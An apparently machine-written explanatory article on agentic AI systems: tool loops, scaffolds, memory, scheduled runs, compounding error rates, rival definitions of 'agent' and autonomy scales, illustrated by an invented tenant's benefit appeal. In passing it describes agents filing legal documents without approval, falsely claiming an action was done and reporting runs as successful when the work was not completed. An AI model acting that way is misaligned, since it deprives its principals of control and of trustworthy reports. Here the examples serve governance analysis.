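# Agentic AI systems: how they differ from models that answer prompts, where they can act, and why this matters for democratic institutions

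## How a language model that answers prompts becomes a system that acts

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, is a computer system in which a language model chooses its own next steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Someone whose rent subsidy has not arrived could ask such a system to find out why, and it might search her email, log in to the benefits office's website and fill in a form there. The first widely used chatbots were instead prompt-responsive, meaning that a person typed a message, the model returned an answer, and the person decided what to do about it.

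Computer scientists spoke of agents long before language models existed. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) distinguishes symbolic agents, which followed hand-written rules, from later agents that learned one kind of task by trial and error. Current agents use a general language model as their controller and can often handle tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Researchers still disagree about which systems count as agents.

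These systems matter politically because of the settings in which they act. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who may do what, and what an act counts as. A sheet of paper is an appeal, a ballot or a contract because rules give it that status. Democratic institutions are the bodies and procedures through which citizens govern themselves or hold power to account, such as elections, parliaments, courts and public agencies. Their designers mostly assumed that people would read, decide and sign. Whether software that takes steps on its own strains that assumption depends a good deal on how the software works.

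### What a single model call does

A language model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images and sound, and produces text. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. To use the model, a program sends it text, called the prompt, and receives a continuation. Each exchange is called a model call. Besides what the user typed, the prompt usually includes standing instructions from the developer and the conversation so far, and it may also include a document.

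All of this has to fit into the context window. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The company compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write a call to a language model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The call does not change the model's parameters, so the next call has no information about it unless the new prompt includes it. A chatbot appears to remember the previous message because the software around the model puts the earlier conversation into each new prompt. Once the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, the software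 has to drop or compress some of it.

The output is also only text. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a large language model "cannot act; it can only produce text." A model can write "I have sent your appeal" when no appeal has been sent.

### From a tool call to a loop

What turns text into action is ordinary software around the model, the scaffold. (Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness, and define an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.) The developer describes some tools in the prompt, giving each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. Developers train models to respond, where a tool fits, with a structured request in place of ordinary prose. That request is a tool call. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The cycle then runs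 as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, for instance a search of the mailbox for "housing benefit".
3. The scaffold runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole of it.
5. The model returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or it returns a final answer and the loop ends.

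A refusal or a length limit can also end the loop, and developers often cap the number of rounds. Otherwise, the loop stops when the model's output indicates that the task is done, even if it is not. Saying that the model "chooses" means that the text it produces determines what the scaffold does next, and does not require assuming that the model has a will.

In many agents, the model writes out some reasoning between tool calls, a design known as the reason-and-act loop, or ReAct. Arunkumar and colleagues formalize this cycle. At step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ, which covers only part of the state of its environment. It updates its memory Mₜ using the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning and the feedback on its last action. It then generates reasoning Zₜ and an action Aₜ, which changes the environment before the next observation. In a chat, a model's answer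 affects the world only if a person acts on it, and the model receives the result only if the person reports it. An agent's own earlier actions, including its mistakes, shape what it has to work with.

The scaffold has three parts. The perceptual part brings in the user's instructions, web pages, screenshots and the contents of files. The action part turns the model's output into effects by running code or by passing requests to an email service or a bank. The cognitive part supports the model's processing with memory, planning routines and programs that check a result before the system acts on it. The action part limits what the system can do. Weber notes that the surrounding system, not the model, holds the passwords and service connections, so a model without a payment tool cannot pay anyone. These connections also make false statements more serious. A reader may catch an invented date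 in a chat answer, but an agent can enter that date straight into a form.

### Memory, subagents and runs that nobody starts by hand

The basic loop retains nothing after it ends, so developers give the model a place to store notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the model uses tool calls to create, read, change and delete files that persist between sessions. The model's parameters do not change, and the saved text affects a later run only if that run loads it into the context window.

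Memory within a run also costs money, since each call carries the accumulated history and longer prompts cost more. Trimming the history saves money but can make the agent less reliable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this on nine models with tasks such as tracking account balances, shortening the text that the models could refer to while keeping the number of operations constant. Success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full one. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were small or old, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent does better with less to read.

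An agent can also call other agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, as Weber describes it, a lead agent draws up a strategy and hands parts of the question to subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent is another model in a loop with its own prompt. The lead agent then combines their findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. The person who asked the question sees one report and may not know how many searches produced it.

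The last addition is a way for the system to start work without a new human message. Anthropic's coding agent can begin a run on a schedule, on a request from another program or on an event in a code repository. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes similar triggers, including the arrival of an email, and a limit of 720 event-triggered runs a day per user. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs. When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may create a weekly update task that the user never set up.

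An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works, and triggers make the connection between the two less direct. Under Anthropic's rules, a saved prompt that starts a run does not count as live input from the user or as consent to particular actions during the run. Yet anything the agent does through the user's linked accounts appears under the user's name. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by pausing a task when an action needs approval. Anthropic's run history marks a run "succeeded" when the session ends without a reported failure, so the label does not establish that the agent completed the work.

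### Seven forms of application, and what separates them

Products built from these parts go by many names. Weber's October 2026 survey describes seven recurring forms and illustrates them with 22 systems. She counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, so her "agent calls" are model calls in the sense used above.

| Form | What it is | Model calls per task | Where the user steps in |
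|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A dialogue with a general model | One | Each answer |
| Custom agent | A stored prompt for a recurring task | One | Each answer |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Software fetches passages from a document collection and the model answers from them | One | Each answer |
| Agentic retrieval | The model decides what to look up | Not established | Each answer |
| AI-enhanced workflow | A predefined process with model calls at some steps | Fixed by the process | Optional checkpoints |
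| Copilot | An assistant that operates a host program | Two: one to identify the request, one to carry it out | The result of each action |
| Coding agent | A reason-and-act loop that can delegate to subagents | Open | Final result only |

The most informative column is the number of calls. When a programmer has fixed that number, someone could list the kinds of step before the run begins and decide which need a human check. In a coding agent, the model's output determines the number and order of calls, so nobody, including the developer, can write that list beforehand. A cap on the loop limits the length of the list but doesn't determine what will be on it. Weber finds the same shift behind a change in marketing. Vendors used "copilot" for products that took single steps while the user watched, and their move to "agent" coincided with multi-step plans where the user sees only the outcome.

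The number of model calls does not measure how much a system can affect. Anthropic's Research feature runs an open-ended loop, but its tools only retrieve information, while a workflow with only two model calls may send letters to thousands of people overnight. The survey is limited because Weber classified the systems alone, partly from vendors' descriptions, and because real products mix the forms. For example, a chat window may be the interface to an agent.

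### One late payment, four systems

An invented case illustrates the difference. A tenant's housing benefit was due from her local council on the first of the month but has not arrived, and her rent is due on the tenth. She does not know that the council has suspended the payment because it has no current proof of her rent, or that she has one month to appeal.

She might ask a chatbot. It suggests checking her online account and asking for the decision in writing, and offers to draft a letter. She may follow the advice or ignore it.

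A tenants' charity might instead run a fixed workflow. The tenant fills in a web form, and one model call classifies her problem as "late", "reduced" or "refused". A second call adds a few sentences to a standard letter, which the software emails to the council. The program fixes the order of these steps in advance, and it sends the letter even if her problem fits none of the three categories.

With an agent, she writes "find out why my benefit is late and sort it out". The model first searches her mailbox and finds nothing. It then opens her benefits account and finds a notice of suspension. In response, it searches for her tenancy agreement, looks up the council's rules on appeals, and drafts an appeal. If the notice had given a different reason, the later steps would have been different. The scaffold stops before filing the appeal and shows it to her, and she corrects and approves it.

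The standing agent has the same model and tools. Months earlier, she gave it access to her accounts and told it to keep her benefits in order. On the second of the month, the agent runs on schedule, finds no payment, works through the same steps and files the appeal, which she learns about from a notification.

| System | Who or what picks the next step | What has changed before a person reads about it |
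|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | The tenant | Nothing outside the conversation |
| Fixed workflow | The programmer, in advance | The council has received a standard letter |
| Agent with approval | The model, up to the filing; the tenant decides on that | The agent has opened her accounts and copied personal documents into its context; it has filed nothing |
| Standing agent | The model, including whether to file | An appeal exists in her name, with whatever statements of fact it contains |

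The two agents differ only in what starts them and whether they may act without approval, and both could use the same model. The workflow gives the model no choice of steps, but it changes more before anyone reviews its work than the agent that waits for approval does. Choosing steps and acting without review are therefore separate properties, and the standing agent has both.

Filing the appeal is also hard to undo. An appeal is a formal act that may oblige the council to respond, and it puts the tenant on record as having filed even if she later withdraws it. If the model misread the tenancy agreement, a false statement about her rent is now in a public file under her name.

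### How small errors add up

A misreading of that kind becomes more likely as a task gets longer. If a task takes 50 steps, all of which have to go right, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95.1% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold therefore reduces failures of the whole task from about two in five to about one in twenty.

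*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the chance of completing a task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its chance of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that is 99% accurate per step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate, 693. The paper draws the optimistic lesson that gains that look trivial on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

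The formula assumes that each step's accuracy is constant and independent of what came before, and that an agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asking them to keep a running total. They then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse most models did later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The strongest of them, a version of GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

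Mittal also found that accuracy declined within long runs, from an average of 0.58 per step in the first third to 0.44 in the last. In a task where models had to use tool calls to follow a hidden chain, seven of the nine models always succeeded at two hops, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Those figures describe older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so they are weak evidence of how far current models get. The more useful finding is that agents rarely recovered after their first error.

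Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. He revised this in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate declines as tasks get longer for every model examined. According to *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate formula predicts and worse on short ones. The findings may be compatible, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can by itself make the average failure rate seem to fall with length, even if errors accumulate within each run.

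*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models over 23,392 runs, found both patterns. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, where the simple formula predicted 33.0%. But the average across all ten fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than the formula would give. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, also reports results both above and below the formula's predictions. The formula is a reasonable first estimate but is not reliable enough to guarantee performance, especially at the high success rates that a benefits office or a court would want. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

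Checking each step makes a long run much more likely to succeed. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and lets the scaffold retry once. Accuracy per step then rises from 99% to 99.89%, and the 50-step run succeeds 94.7% of the time instead of 60.5%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts every step to a vote, sampling answers until one leads by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy per step, requiring a two-vote lead raises the success rate of the 50-step run to 99.5%. The system completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs, without a mistake.

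The method suits the puzzle because the puzzle splits into tiny steps, each with one correct move. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model misunderstands the council's rule on deadlines, it will probably do so in most samples, and the wrong answer will win the vote. Retrying is safe only if the failed step did no harm. An agent can repeat a failed mailbox search with almost no consequences, but repeating a payment may mean paying twice. For the tenant, a check is therefore most useful just before the appeal is submitted, when a mistake about her rent can still be corrected in the draft.

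## Definitions of an AI agent, tested on borderline systems

Whether the system that filed the tenant's appeal counts as an agent depends on the definition used. A single survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found around ten definitions, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a comparison of official definitions published by the French data protection authority. Much of the disagreement is harmless, but it matters when a legislator has to say which systems a rule covers. The difficulty then comes from borderline systems.

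### Five definitions and six systems

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the broadest of the influential definitions. On their account, a thing counts as an agent if someone can describe it as taking in its surroundings with sensors and affecting them with effectors, the parts it uses to act.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition to separate software agents from ordinary programs. An autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that influence what it senses later. A payroll program that reads timesheets and prints payslips fails the last condition, because the payslips do not change what it reads next.

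Shavit and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define agentic AI systems as those whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance." Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science, then define AI agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and consequential "goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control."

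*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) distinguishes between "AI agent" and "agentic AI", which many writers use interchangeably. The OECD's summary of that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

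The table applies these definitions to a thermostat and five systems built on language models. Few of the verdicts come from the sources that give the definitions, and several are debatable.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes: its heating changes its next reading | No: an engineer fixed its rule | Hardly: one simple task | Neither term |
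| Plain chat model | Yes, if reading and writing text count | Doubtful: only the user's reply connects its output to its next input | No | Borderline: it affects the world only through its reader | Neither term |
| Chat with web search | Yes | Arguably: its query determines what it reads next | Doubtful: the run is short | Borderline | AI agent, if searching is acting |
| Fixed workflow | Yes | No: its letter does not change what it reads next | No: a programmer fixed the steps | Hardly: the programmer directs it | Doubtful |
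| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI agent; agentic AI if it co-ordinates subagents |
| Standing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI agent; agentic AI only if it co-ordinates other agents |

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat qualifies as an agent under the traditional definition, but that people who write about language models now use the word more narrowly. A thermostat also passes Franklin and Graesser's test if a temperature chosen by the householder can count as the thermostat's "own" agenda. Such a broad definition suits a textbook that needs one vocabulary for robots and software, but it would be hard for a council to use in regulation because it would also cover heating controls. The OECD's definition excludes simple thermostats because it builds on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which must infer from its input how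 to produce an output, while a simple thermostat only compares two numbers.

Official bodies disagree about whether a web search counts as an action. Inria, the French research institute for computer science, characterises agentic AI by its "autonomy in action (rather than merely access to information)" in an article quoted by Darous. On that view, searching the web does not make a chat model an agent. Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), gives "searching the web" as an example of an action. Whether searches should count probably depends on the rule in question. They matter for a rule about how much personal data a system gathers, but not for one about who may alter public records.

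The fixed workflow used by the tenants' charity classifies a problem and emails a standard letter. It fails most of the narrower tests. Kapoor and colleagues consider a system more agentic when a language model determines the order of steps, and here a programmer has already set that order. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical uses, likewise says that several model calls, external tools or multiple agents are not enough to make a system agentic. The system must also plan, keep track of context, select actions, assess the results and adapt. These tests seem to match what the word means, but they're a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems that only execute predefined workflows may require minimal oversight, yet the charity's workflow sends its letter to the council before anyone has read it.

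The OECD's narrower term, "agentic AI", has a different drawback. It excludes a standing agent with access to someone's bank account if that agent works alone, but may include a lead agent that co-ordinates a group of agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report for drawing much the same line. They argue that a system's capacity for harm comes from its loop and tool permissions and has little to do with the number of models. The criticism is fair for any rule that covers only "agentic AI". It has less force against the OECD's vocabulary as a whole, because the OECD still calls the lone system an AI agent and co-ordinated groups may well need their own rules.

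The last two rows of the table are nearly identical because none of the five definitions considers who or what starts a run. They therefore don't distinguish a coding agent that a programmer has just instructed from a standing agent that begins work at night on a schedule. In the tenant's case, how the run started determined whether the tenant read a draft or a notification.

### Whether the word is still useful

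*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that disagreement over what counts as an agent now causes problems. Bent points to two papers from the same conference that both focus on agents. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Each test of "agents" measures whatever its creators assumed an agent to be, so little can be inferred from its results about systems that fit another definition.

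Companies also define agents differently. Bent quotes Anthropic, which defines agents as systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and the software company LangChain, which says an agent uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". A program in which the model makes a single choice between two branches would meet LangChain's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

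The complaint predates language models. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". To address this problem, Bent sets three minimum requirements for an agent and grades the systems that meet them.

- **Environmental impact.** The system takes actions that meaningfully and persistently alter its environment, and someone can observe or measure the change.
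- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It pursues objectives through planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to conditions along the way.
- **State awareness.** It maintains a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and that persists between interactions.

Bent then grades systems that meet the minimum requirements on how they interact with their environment, how complex their goals are, how consistently they operate over time, how they learn, and how autonomous they are. Bent calls this "agenticness" to distinguish it from agency in the philosophical sense. Simple chatbots fail the minimum requirements, while a robot vacuum cleaner passes. A language model with tools is an edge case, and whether it passes depends on how the developer has built the system.

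These requirements classify the thermostat and the fixed workflow better than the older definitions do, because the thermostat does not plan and the workflow does not adapt. But a research agent that runs a hundred searches and writes a report would fail the impact test if it changed nothing outside the conversation, even though the model chose every step. The third requirement is ambiguous because "interactions" could mean steps within one run or separate sessions. Any tool loop satisfies the first reading. Under the second, a coding agent that deletes a database would still fail if it stored no notes between sessions.

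Definitions also differ on what counts as impact. Bent holds that simple chatbots have no meaningful effect on their environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute some impact to a chat model because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Bent's narrower reading is workable for a benefits office, but in an election, a system's influence on people's opinions may be its most important effect.

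Bent considers the objection that stricter boundaries could exclude valuable research, and cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng as someone who prefers an inclusive use of the term. Ng helpfully describes a grey zone between a model prompted once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. The title of Bent's paper overstates the case a little. People who disagree about whether web search counts agree that coding agents do, and a vague term can still be useful in clear cases. The risk is that someone writes it into a rule or a test without saying which definition applies.

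### Four scales and what they measure

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel focus less on the boundary between agents and other systems. They rate each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and call the result its "agentic profile". The levels below come from their April 2025 preprint.

*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Its scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and is adapted from the levels of automation engineers use for cars. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight.

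*Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. The preprint rates it by the size of the system's effects (minor, intermediate or comprehensive) and by whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" (people have to turn the output into effects) or physical. The level equals the sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for the size of the effects and 0 points for a simulated environment, 1 for a mediated one or 2 for a physical one. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in every environment.

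At the lowest level of *goal complexity* (GC.1), a system pursues a single goal directly. At GC.3 it can break goals into subgoals, and at GC.4 it has to balance and order many subgoals. At GC.5 it can also generate its own goals and interpret vague objectives. *Generality* ranges from mastery of one task, such as a single game (G.1), to the ability to do every kind of human cognitive work (G.5).

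The preprint profiles four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 (November 2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) are early examples of a chat model and a tool-using one, and current systems are much more capable than both. Claude scores one level higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity because it could carry out longer sequences of steps without direct supervision and have some direct effects through its tools. The two score the same on generality, since ChatGPT-3.5 could already discuss almost anything. The comparison can't show how much the tools contributed to Claude's higher scores,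 because the two systems also used different models, and the preprint attributes Claude's higher goal complexity partly to stronger reasoning.

Separate ratings are useful because a single score for how agentic a system is would hide information regulators need. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, even though a mistake by AlphaGo only loses a game. The profiles also show that "across multiple domains" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition cannot be a strict requirement, since AlphaGo operates in only one.

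The efficacy scale works less well. Taken literally, it rates a thermostat E.3, the same as Claude with its tools, because a thermostat has minor effects in a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting. A more serious problem is that some effects fit none of the three environments. When the standing agent files an appeal, it changes the tenant's legal position without moving a physical object or needing a person to act on its output. Payments, contracts and official records have similar effects, and these are the effects that matter most to public institutions.

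The goal scale is also outdated. Its top level combines generating new goals with interpreting vague ones, but people now routinely give agents vague instructions such as "find out why my benefit is late and sort it out". Handling such a request does not mean that an agent has acquired goals of its own.

### The argument for a difference in kind

Osmond and Jego argue that scales of autonomy misdescribe the technology. They call the idea a fallacy and find it in the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and an earlier Singaporean framework, which they say all put chatbots and agents on the same spectrum.

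On this view, agents and models that answer prompts are different kinds of thing, because only agents can begin and continue actions. A model that answers prompts produces text and stops, and a person decides what happens next. An agent can act because a scaffold executes its tool calls and returns the results to it. Osmond and Jego call the change from a single model call to a repeating loop a "structural, architectural difference in kind". Raji and Bashir draw a looser contrast between generative AI, which waits for a prompt, and agentic AI, which is proactive. The first can suggest an itinerary, and the second can also book the trip and check that it doesn't clash with other plans.

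Osmond and Jego do explain why a model's power is the wrong test of whether it is an agent. They say that a state-of-the-art model which only generates text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database is "highly agentic". They make this point against the G7's guiding principles, which single out "the most advanced" models. However, "highly" implies that agency comes in degrees, and it's hard to see how they could do without the word.

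They also use two tests. One is the loop, and the other comes from their definition of autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution. The tenant's four systems showed that a system can pass one test and fail the other. Only her standing agent is autonomous by both.

**Agents also start from prompts.** Someone has to give an agent its goal, and even a standing agent needs a schedule or an event to start it. The Bank of Singapore advertised a tool that could "independently start tasks", but Osmond and Jego themselves point out that it does nothing until an employee uploads documents. If beginning an action means starting without any outside cause, no agent does so, and it is doubtful that people do.

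The argument can still hold without the word "begin" if it claims only that an agent continues an action, which is true of every system with a working tool loop. An answering model gives one reply to a request, but an agent may take forty actions, most of which the person who made the request never specified. The connection between what a person asked for and what the agent does is even looser with a standing agent, because an email from a stranger may start a run.

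A developer can use the same model, with identical weights, in both a chat product and an agent. The distinction between the two therefore belongs to the whole system, which includes the model, scaffold, tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of a single underlying model can vary greatly with its environment and scaffold. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) also treats agency as a property of the system, with three dimensions: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. This means a safety test of the model alone cannot establish what a product built on it will be able to do.

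This reply is a little too simple, because the model also affects a system's agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes to measure and control agency through representation engineering, which works on patterns of activity inside the model. Developers also train models on long tasks with tools, which changes the weights. A chat product and an agent may share a model today, but it is not the model the developer would have produced for chat alone. This supports the argument in one way, since agents are more than old chatbots with software attached. But it weakens the idea of a clean division, because the effects of that training are present in the chat product too.

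**Chat products now run tool loops.** According to Darous, ChatGPT was only a language model at its release in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023, image generation that October, and a standard way of connecting to many other applications in June 2025. The French company Mistral took its assistant Le Chat through similar steps, ending with third-party applications in May 2026. Either product may now give a plain answer to one message and carry out a chain of actions in response to the next.

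The same product can therefore be an agent in one use and not in another, and sometimes this changes between two messages in the same conversation. This complicates the argument only slightly, but it makes drafting a law much harder. A list of "agents" and "chatbots" by brand name would be out of date almost at once, so a rule would have to refer to what a system can do in a given configuration. The permissions a user has granted would then matter as much as the product's description.

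**Agency comes in degrees.** Kapoor and colleagues, Bent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a spectrum. According to Kapoor and colleagues, a system is more agentic if its environment and goals are more complex, if it is less supervised, and if its design lets the model use tools, plan and direct the flow of the program. This is the most serious of the four objections, since all of those features vary. For example, a loop may contain two steps or two thousand, and it may have access to a calculator or to a bank account.

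Whether a system has a loop is still a yes-or-no question, even if almost everything that makes the loop important is a matter of degree. A threshold on a scale can also matter a great deal. People mature gradually, but electoral law gives them a vote from a particular birthday, and voters and non-voters differ in legal standing. There must be a reason for where a threshold is set, and a badly placed one does damage. Osmond and Jego warn that a regulator who reserves "agentic AI" for levels 4 and 5 of a scale creates a safe harbour for systems at level 3, where a single model already plans and executes actions in several steps.

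The loop alone is a weak candidate for the threshold, because even a model that runs two searches and summarises them uses a loop. A better candidate for public institutions is whether a system can take an action with outside effects that no person has chosen or approved. The standing agent crosses that threshold when it files the appeal. The fixed workflow does not, because a programmer chose its letter, and neither does the agent that asks before it files. This threshold does not separate two kinds of technology. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capability, and the tenant's case supports this. If the developer added one approval step, her standing agent would no longer cross the threshold, even with the same model, tools and loop.

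## Autonomy: what a system can do, may do and does do alone

People use "autonomy" to mean what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, or how much it actually does without anyone stepping in. Adding an approval step to the tenant's agent changes what it is allowed to do, but not what it can do. None of these meanings implies free will, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, also uses the word only for automation without a person in the loop.

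Capability is whether a system can finish a task unaided. Permission is what its principal, its developer or the law allows it to do without asking. Use is how independently it works in practice.

The tenant's standing agent can illustrate how what a system is able to do, what it is allowed to do and what it actually does alone can differ. Suppose it can prepare a correct appeal without help nine times out of ten, and she lets it file without asking her. For eleven months the payment arrives on time, so each month the agent checks one date and stops. Its capability and permission are high, but it has done almost nothing on its own. Then she reads about someone else's botched appeal and starts requiring her approval for every filing. When the next payment goes missing, the agent sends a draft to her phone and she taps "approve" without opening it. She has reduced the agent's permission, but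 the council still receives an appeal that no person has read.

A laboratory test can measure what a system is able to do alone, and a settings page may list what it is allowed to do, but only records of real runs show what it does in practice. Evidence about one of these is often a poor guide to the others.

### Two scales, and a distinction they leave out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the principal dictates everything, to A.5, where the system needs no oversight. An A.1 system handles a single automated task. An A.2 system handles a range of them, but the principal has to be ready to take over at any moment. An A.3 system needs the principal only for critical decisions, and an A.4 system needs no help as long as circumstances stay within certain limits.

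Most of these descriptions combine what the system can do with what the principal has to do. That makes sense for cars, where the scale comes from, because a driver has to watch the road when the car can't drive itself, but it fits software less well. Suppose an agent could handle all of the tenant's dealings with the council, but its developer has made it ask her before filing anything. The agent belongs at A.5 if judged by its ability, but at A.3 if judged by its reliance on her for critical decisions.

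*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, avoids this by grading only how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. The five levels are named after the user's role. To show that a developer can choose among them, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

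| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about direction and sources; the user can pause it and request changes |
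| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at obstacles, such as a missing password, or for actions that need the user's approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its log or shut it off |

This scale measures permission, which is separate from how much an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. They also warn against treating L4 as much safer than L5. If an agent fails to earn money alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve", the two levels carry similar risks.

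Their proposed test, however, depends partly on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent with no user involvement and rates it L5 if it passes. If it fails, the evaluator lets a user approve actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. But an agent that always stops for approval would stall in the first run however capable it was. An L4 rating would therefore not show whether the agent was unable to finish alone or not allowed to.

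Feng and his co-authors propose that an independent body use such tests to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a new certificate. The certificates would help a council decide which agents to admit to its website, but they could not show whether a particular user reads what she approves.

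Both scales mostly concern how an agent carries out work that someone has given it. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar call this task autonomy and distinguish it from role autonomy, where the system also chooses which tasks to take on. If a tenant tells an agent to appeal one decision and it manages without help, it has task autonomy. If she tells it to keep her benefits in order, it also has some role autonomy, because it decides whether a late payment calls for an appeal, a polite email or nothing. The difference can be large in a public office, where an official who also chooses which cases to open has more power than one who only decides the cases on her desk.

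### How far agents can get without help

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised one of the most widely cited measures of capability, the time horizon. It gives models tasks that people have also completed and records how long the people took. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may finish them in twenty minutes.

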